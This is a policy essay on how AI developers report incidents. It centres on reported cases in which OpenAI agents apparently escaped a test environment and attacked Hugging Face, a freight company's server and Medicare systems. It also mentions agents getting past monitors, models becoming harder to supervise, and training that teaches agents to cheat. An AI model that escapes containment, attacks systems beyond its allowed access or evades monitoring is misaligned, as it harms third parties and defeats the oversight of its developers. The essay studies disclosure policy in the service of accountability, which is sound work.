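Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI research from November, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state measures OpenAI's monitoring against the company's own published Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A company can therefore create legal risk by publishing a safety policy as well as by reporting that it broke one.

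California could probably have sued without the voluntary reports, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. But the state would have known much less about the earlier warnings, which are its best evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

OpenAI's silence has also become part of the case. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so investigators learned of more than 50 that the public didn't know about. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details and answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had been transparent and engaged constructively with the attorney general. If OpenAI had published all 80 incidents in August, the state would have had more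 examples of lost control but a weaker argument that the company hid them.

The lawsuit could cost OpenAI very little or a great deal, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reports that the maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting large numbers of misleading marketing communications about its pelvic mesh products as separate violations. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

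A lawsuit has also drawn on Anthropic's disclosures. In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic had disclosed about a month earlier. It also quotes an amended share prospectus, only days old, in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the insurance industry to cover.

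Disclosure gives plaintiffs material, but the threat of legal action has not stopped OpenAI from publishing. It released its most damaging report three weeks after the attorneys general wrote, and published more in October and November, though outsiders cannot tell what its lawyers removed.

### What lawyers do to an investigation

In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million customers and applicants from the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do much the same work but report to them. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over, because it hadn't shown that the report would have looked substantially different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the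 report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A district judge upheld the order the following month.

The ruling gave lawyers a reason to keep reports short, restrict who reads them, or avoid writing them at all. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on cyber incidents, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often directed investigators not to write a report or recommend better defences in writing. Lawyers also limited what investigators could tell the hacked company's own staff and its insurer. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz, 2023), a related study, found that the extra contracts and legal steps slowed the response to incidents.

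This is good evidence of how lawyers behave, but interviews can't show how many later breaches a written recommendation would have prevented. The studies also concern companies that criminals had attacked. A developer whose own agent broke in has more to fear from a written finding, so its lawyers would probably be stricter about putting findings in writing. McGregor's advice that AI companies should have lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements follows the same logic.

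Medical apology laws offer some evidence on whether legal protection would help. Many American states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws did not reduce malpractice claims. Doctors who did not perform surgery became more likely to be sued, perhaps because apologies alerted patients to mistakes they would otherwise have missed. A rule about evidence can't prevent that, and a disclosure could similarly alert the owner of a server that an agent has broken into.

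After the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia et al., 2010). The study had no control group, and malpractice claims in Michigan were already falling, but it suggests that disclosure doesn't have to lead to more lawsuits if the company also offers to pay.

### Protections for a report and for the facts in it

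Existing laws protect different things, and none of the four in the table cancels liability for the incident itself.

| Rule | What it shields | What others can still use |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (reporting duty not yet in force) | The report, and documents created solely to prepare it | Logs, emails and other records that exist anyway |
| US air-accident investigations | The safety board's report, including its finding of probable cause, in suits for damages | Factual reports by its investigators, and other evidence |
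| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | The act of sharing threat information, such as an attacker's technical traces | Evidence of the company's own negligence |
| Australia's "limited use" rule | Information that a company volunteers to cyber agencies about an incident | The same facts, if a regulator obtains them through its own powers |

CIRCIA also stops governments from taking enforcement action against a company using information that comes only from its report, except for regulators that accept the report in place of one they require. A company that doesn't report loses much of this protection, because if CISA has to subpoena the information, it can pass it to regulators and prosecutors. California's SB 53 has no comparable rule. It exempts reports from public records requests but doesn't stop the state from using them in court.

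The air-accident rule suits a system in which an independent board collects the evidence. Families can't quote the board's conclusion about why the aircraft crashed, but they can use its factual findings and hire their own experts. If a law gave a developer's own report the same protection, the freight company would have no independent findings to use.

The 2015 act's protection has been unreliable. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025, then revived it for short periods, and an extension passed in early 2026 ran only to 30 September. A company would have to check whether Congress had renewed it again before relying on it. The act would also do little for a developer explaining its own failure, because it protects companies that share warnings about threats.

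Australia is considering protections better suited to AI developers. Its 2024 cyber laws include a limited-use rule designed for organisations that suffer cyber incidents. When they volunteer information, agencies generally can't use it for civil enforcement against them, and courts generally can't accept it as evidence. The government's review of the Medicare access recommended exploring "analogous" protections for AI developers and others who disclose AI incidents or near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

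A safe harbour goes further than these rules because it removes some of the penalty. The FAA's waiver for pilots who report their own mistakes is the best-known example. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports about AI. Kolt and Brass, who also suggested anonymised reports, want to protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. They also want to punish companies that misreport negligently or deliberately.

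### Can a company confess its way out?

The freight company's owner would have good reason to dislike a safe harbour. If the developer could escape the consequences by filing a form, it would have less reason to fix what went wrong. The owner might also lose the evidence needed to recover the cost, since the company's logs record a break-in but not the developer's mistakes.

Supporters of a safe harbour usually answer that the law can protect the report while leaving the underlying facts usable in court, exclude reckless conduct and late reports, and preserve victims' right to sue. Each condition helps, but some are harder to apply than they look.

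If the law protects only the report, a lot of other evidence can still be used in a lawsuit. The freight company could demand the April log and question the engineer who wrote "network fault" in it, but only if it knew the log existed. The law should therefore require the developer to give the affected party a plain statement of what happened and to preserve the records behind it. The protection should cover the developer's analysis of causes and its proposals for improvement. Engineers could then write that their company should have caught the problem in April, which is the kind of statement lawyers now discourage.

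Excluding reckless conduct from the protection is fair, since a company that knowingly runs a dangerous test shouldn't be able to avoid penalties by filing a report. But nobody knows whether a court will call the conduct reckless until long after the report is due. California accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, so the state would surely have argued that such an exclusion applied to the Hugging Face attack. If companies lose the protection in every serious case, it won't encourage them to report those cases. One solution is to restore the fines for reckless conduct but still keep the report out of evidence.

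A strict cut-off for late reports can also backfire. If Australia had offered protection for 15 days after discovery, it would have ended on 27 August in the Medicare case, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. After that date, the rule would have given the company no reason to write. It would be better for the protection to shrink with each week of delay.

Victims should always keep their claims for compensation. They did not agree to the test and gain little from a lesson that helps other companies. A pilot would be easiest to start with near misses, because they usually have no victim whose claim the protection could weaken.

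### When silence is cheaper

A company that cares only about money will report an incident if reporting costs less than its expected loss from staying silent, or R < p × (L + F). Here R is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that someone discovers the incident if the company stays silent, L is the ordinary cost of the incident once it is public, and F is the extra penalty for concealment.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting the freight incident would cost the developer $20 million: $5 million in compensation to the freight company, $12 million in fines and other lawsuits, and $3 million in lost business and staff time. If the developer hid the incident and was found out, it would pay the same $20 million plus a $1 million fine for not reporting, New York's maximum for a first violation. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $2.1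 million. The cost of reporting would have to fall by about 90 per cent before this company chose to report.

The table changes one part of the example at a time, then combines the changes. The second row assumes that keeping the report out of court saves $4 million of the fines and lawsuits, and the safe harbour removes all $12 million. A company that stays silent gets neither benefit.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
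|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20m | 10% | $21m | $2.1m | Silence |
| Report kept out of court | $16m | 10% | $21m | $2.1m | Silence |
| Safe harbour | $8m | 10% | $21m | $2.1m | Silence |
| Concealment fine of $200m | $20m | 10% | $220m | $22m | Report |
| Better detection | $20m | 50% | $21m | $10.5m | Silence |
| Safe harbour and better detection | $8m | 50% | $21m | $10.5m | Report |
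| Safe harbour, some extra detection, $10m fine | $8m | 30% | $30m | $9m | Report |

A safe harbour on its own fails here because the chance of discovery is so low. However, it does mean that a smaller concealment fine or a lower chance of discovery is enough. At a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed $180 million without the safe harbour but only $60 million with it. If the fine stays at $1 million, the chance of discovery has to exceed 95 per cent without the safe harbour but only 38 per cent with it.

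OpenAI's quick announcement about Hugging Face and its slow notice to Services Australia fit this account fairly well, but Anthropic's voluntary disclosures don't. Companies also care about their reputation, their staff and sometimes about doing the right thing.

The formula also shows a problem with the "failure to prevent" offence that Australia's review suggested exploring. It would apply when a model does harm and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI won't face criminal penalties over the Medicare access. The offence would give developers a strong reason to prevent incidents, but it would apply whether or not the company reported the incident. If it added $30 million to the cost of the freight incident, reporting would cost $50 million, while the expected cost of silence would rise only to $5.1 million. The limited-use rule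 might not reassure the company, because agencies can use volunteered information to investigate crimes.

The review also suggests criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which would work the other way if they covered deliberate failure to report. Australia could adopt both suggestions and let courts treat a prompt report as evidence of reasonable steps. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because, he says, "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The table partly supports him, because a $1 million fine barely changes the result, but a national law could easily set a fine of $60 million.

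Kolt and Brass suggest a different kind of penalty for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. This avoids a long fight to collect a fine, but a company would lose its deposit only if someone discovered what it had hidden.

One report can also expose other incidents. California began with a single attack and learned of more than 80 losses of control. A company with a backlog of unreported incidents will weigh that risk before making its first report, and the longer it stays silent, the more tempting it becomes to remain so. A temporary safe harbour for old incidents, open for perhaps six months after a reporting law takes effect, would give companies a reason to search their logs and report everything at once. Victims would keep their claims, and after the six months companies would face the full penalty for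 any old incident they had found but not reported.

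## How much can be published without helping attackers?

If a safe harbour persuaded companies to write franker reports, those reports would also contain more that a criminal could use. The freight developer's full report describes a way into a server through software that several hundred other businesses run. The public version could leave that out, and readers would lose little. But the developer could give the same reason for not mentioning the alert that nobody read, and that omission would protect only the developer.

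### Four kinds of dangerous detail

| What a report may reveal | Who could use it | How long the danger lasts | In the freight case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unpatched flaw | Anyone able to turn it into an attack | Until most users have installed a fix | The hole in the file-transfer software |
| A working attack method | The same people, and others with less skill | While some systems remain unpatched, or longer if the method doesn't depend on one flaw | The steps from the flaw to the administrator's password |
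| How capable a model is at attacking | Rival developers, governments, and criminals choosing their tools | Until models of similar ability are widely available | The agent found the flaw without help |
| A weakness in the developer's safeguards | People trying to misuse its models or break into its network | Until the developer fixes it, though other developers may share it | Nobody reads alerts at the weekend |

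The public mostly needs facts that are not in the table, such as the date, the number of agents, the harm, the earlier warnings and the time it took to stop the attack. OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face, in July, left out the number of agents and the June alert, though neither would have helped an attacker much.

Even a product's name can help an attacker, because it shows where to look. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, accepts that risk. About a week after privately reporting a flaw, it publishes the name of the product and its owner, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). This is fairly safe for a product as large as Windows, but it would be less safe for a small program, where an attacker has less code to search.

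### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Security researchers have faced this problem for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they usually follow these steps:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and privately reports it to the software's owner.
2. If the owner doesn't answer, the finder asks a coordinator, such as a national cyber agency, to step in.
3. The owner writes and tests a fix, and may quietly warn companies that distribute the software.
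4. The owner releases the fix and tells users to install it.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, either after users have had time to install the fix or when a deadline expires.

The deadline gives the owner a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, an owner had 90 days to release a fix, and if it did so in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details. On 13 November, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a simpler rule, under which the team publishes 90 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not the owner has fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. A separate Google policy sets a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

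AI developers have written policies for the flaws their own models find. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its disclosure limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a person generally checks each report before the company sends it, and the target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives the owner less reason to act quickly, because it does not commit to a timetable and OpenAI usually publishes only with the owner's consent, though it reserves the right to go ahead if the owner does nothing.

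If the freight developer reported the file-transfer flaw on 8 June, a 90-day limit would expire on 6 September and a 30-day limit on 8 July. The seven-day limit, which would expire on 15 June, might apply instead because the agent had used the flaw against a real business, but these policies don't specify whether a developer's own agent counts as an attacker. Publishing the details on 15 June would be risky if the agent was the only intruder, because criminals would learn of the flaw before most users could fix it. The developer should ask for a fix or a workaround within a week, but publish the details that early only if someone finds signs of another intruder.

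### Europe's duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that make software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers file through a single platform, which sends each report to their national response team and to ENISA. The national team then shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

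The duty falls on whoever makes the flawed software, so the freight developer would not have to report, but its warning to the maker of the file-transfer software could start that company's 24-hour reporting deadline. Even this is uncertain, because ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a reportable flaw as one that a "malicious actor" is currently exploiting. An agent trying to finish a test may not be malicious, and the developer will normally have stopped it before the maker hears about the flaw. The Commission could resolve this with guidance that covers any use of a flaw without the system owner's permission.

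The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets a national team hold back a notice if the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours, or if the text alone would let someone build an attack. The team can also limit what it sends its counterparts to the information they need to protect their own countries. It may do any of this only when handling restrictions would not be enough, and only for as long as strictly necessary. It must tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to share the rest. Most voluntary redactions in AI have neither an expected end date nor a second body that knows what was removed.

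### When agents find flaws by the thousand

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. Its models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed. Checking the findings slows Anthropic down, and fixing the flaws takes even longer.

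If Anthropic published every flaw by its 90-day deadline, it would expose thousands that are still unrepaired, many of them in software that volunteers maintain. In November it said that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. It also tries to agree on a pace with each project before sending many reports. That is considerate, but it leaves the unreported flaws known only to Anthropic and anyone else who has found them.

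Software flaws found by one party are increasingly found by others too. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find one of them, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Anthropic also reports that different finders are discovering the same flaws more often.

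A rough calculation shows why this favours shorter deadlines. Suppose that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a particular flaw. Over three months, the chance is 14 per cent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30 per cent, the three-month figure becomes 66 per cent, so most of the secrets would be lost before a 90-day deadline expired. The number of flaws matters too. If one agent run turns up 20 flaws, then even at 5 per cent a month an attacker has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of them within a month. (These rates are invented, and the sums assume that each discovery is independent.)

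AI also shortens the time between a fix and an attack. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. Silvanovich now treats the time this takes as roughly zero, which is why Project Zero stopped waiting 30 days after a fix before publishing details. She argues that the wait gave users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, but has cut the period from 45 days to 30. Silvanovich's argument is convincing when applied to capable attackers, who can read the fix. A wait may still hinder people who could copy a published method but couldn't work one out, though better AI tools will leave fewer of them.

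OpenAI wrote a five-stage disclosure plan after two months of work on PHP. Maintainers and their partners first confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around the fix. They then tell organisations that protect many users, such as hosting companies, followed by governments and then a wider group of operators. They publish guidance once the fix is out. Maintainers decide whom to tell early based on how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. These criteria are sensible for agent incidents too, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

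### Does publication speed up attacks or repairs?

Publishing a flaw seems to help both attackers and defenders. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied how quickly companies fixed flaws recorded by two American databases. Once a flaw became public, the company's chance of releasing a fix at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws that finders had published in full with attacks on flaws they had disclosed through restricted channels. Full publication brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, although the total number of attacks did not change. The effect was greater when many flaws were disclosed at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all, so full publication may be more harmful when AI finds flaws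 by the thousand.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that 57 of the reports made in 2026 had closed by early November, 54 of them within 90 days. Another six were overdue and still open. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show that having a deadline caused the repairs. They suggest that the planned limits will be hard to meet, because only 36 of the 57 closed within 60 days, and only 19 within 30. Owners may speed up, but some told Project Zero that others might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

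All this favours publishing after a delay over publishing immediately or never. But the studies are old and concern software flaws. They offer little guidance on publishing a model's abilities or the weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, where there is no patch to wait for.

### What governments do with secret flaws

A confidential report keeps a flaw from criminals, but some of the officials who receive it may want to use the flaw themselves. The US government decides whether to disclose the flaws it knows about or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and Homeland Security. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely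 others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for spying or police work. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year.

The rules favour disclosure in most cases, but outsiders can't check how the board applies them. The NSA, which uses such flaws, also runs the board's secretariat, and an agreement with a seller can keep a flaw out of the process. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, but not how many it kept secret.

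AI incident reports could add to intelligence agencies' stock of attack methods. The federal guidance on control incidents invites developers to report to three agencies, including the NSA. A developer that described its agent's attack in full would give the NSA a working method. This risk has a precedent in China, which since 2021 has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how those reports reach bodies connected with Chinese intelligence.

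The worry that intelligence agencies will exploit reported flaws is reasonable but can be overstated, because they can use AI models to look for flaws themselves. The danger would be much smaller if developers had to report each flaw to the software's maker on the same day they told the government, with a deadline for publication. Officials could then exploit the flaw only until users installed the fix. The law should also forbid agencies from using incident reports to attack anyone, though such a ban would be hard to enforce.

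Theft may be the bigger risk. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. One of them used a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Within weeks the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw and disrupted hospitals across England. Defensive agencies can be breached too. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held security assessments of American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence of theft but warned the companies that it was possible.

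*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, proposes giving governments money to protect the information they receive. Storing less of it would also help. An agency rarely needs to store a working attack, since it can warn other users by sharing the name of the software and the traces the intruder left. The developer can keep the rest and show it to investigators on its own premises.

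### Openness and its limits

A company can publish a lot about an incident without helping attackers. Arnold and Llerena list several questions about the Hugging Face attack from the outside researcher Stephen Casper, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how much effort it took to stop them. A company could answer nearly all of these without describing the attack. The first might require some technical detail, but readers would learn a good deal from knowing that the agents needed one unknown flaw, even if the company didn't identify it.

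Secrecy also makes it easier to hide embarrassing facts. A company can sincerely believe that a detail is dangerous and still be glad of a reason to omit it, and readers who see only that something is missing cannot tell the two motives apart. Restrictions can also turn out tighter than they need to be. In Project Glasswing, organisations used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws, and Anthropic at first required them to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 it let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public (Quartz, 2026).

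The argument for restraint is strongest for methods that others could copy. An account of how agents got past a particular monitor could help someone make another company's agents do the same. Later models might also learn the method, since they are trained on public text. Publishing what a model can do also helps rivals, who learn what is possible and roughly how to achieve it.

Anthropic used that last concern to justify its redactions in METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research, saying that publication could speed up other developers. The concern has some merit, since helping every competitor go faster could do real harm if faster progress leaves less time for safety work. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position, and they left readers with METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. The danger also has no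 natural end, unlike that of a software flaw, which ends when users install the fix, so a company that expects a long race could use this reason for years.

If a training method taught agents to cheat, other developers need to know about it, but the method may also be part of what made the model good. In that case, the company's incident report should have to describe the fault and how to avoid it, but not the complete training method.

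### Different versions for different readers

Tiered disclosure gives each recipient the detail it can act on. For the freight incident, it might look like this:

| Recipient | What it gets | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company and a secure national cyber agency | Everything about the break-in, including the flaw and the agent's traces | How it trained the model |
| Maker of the file-transfer software | The flaw and how to reproduce it | The freight company's name |
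| Other developers | Why the agent attacked, which safeguards failed, and what fixed them | The flaw, the method and the freight company's name |
| Public | What happened and when, how serious it was, the earlier warnings, and what has changed | The flaw and the method, until the release date |

The tier for other developers is the hardest to run, because competitors would exchange information about how they build their products. The Frontier Model Forum has already drawn up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. A regulator could use those arrangements to share incident reports, if companies outside the Forum could receive the reports too.

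Every withheld item should have a release date. A flaw and the method used to exploit it could be published 30 days after the fix, or at the disclosure deadline if there is no fix. Weaknesses in safeguards could be withheld until the developer has repaired them, for perhaps six months at most. Details of a model's abilities could be withheld for a year. A company that wanted longer would have to persuade an outside body, much as a listed company needs the Attorney General's approval to delay a filing on national-security grounds. These periods are guesses, and a regulator should shorten them if AI tools spread faster than expected.

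Readers also need to know that the details released later are the original ones. In its list of reported flaws, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text, for each finding it has not yet revealed. When the details come out, anyone can check them by computing the code again, since even a one-word change would produce a different result. A developer could likewise publish the hash of its full incident report on the day it files the report. But a hash can't show that the text was complete or true, and VulnCheck, a security company, has criticised Anthropic for not publishing the measures behind its severity ratings.

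Someone outside the company therefore has to read both versions. In the outside reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company made the final decision on redactions. If a government body decides instead, it should require the company to justify each cut by citing a specific danger, a trade secret or someone's privacy, and it should publish how many cuts it has allowed for each reason. In the freight report, the reviewer would let the developer hide the name of the file-transfer software until users had a fix, but would restore the mention of the unread alert.
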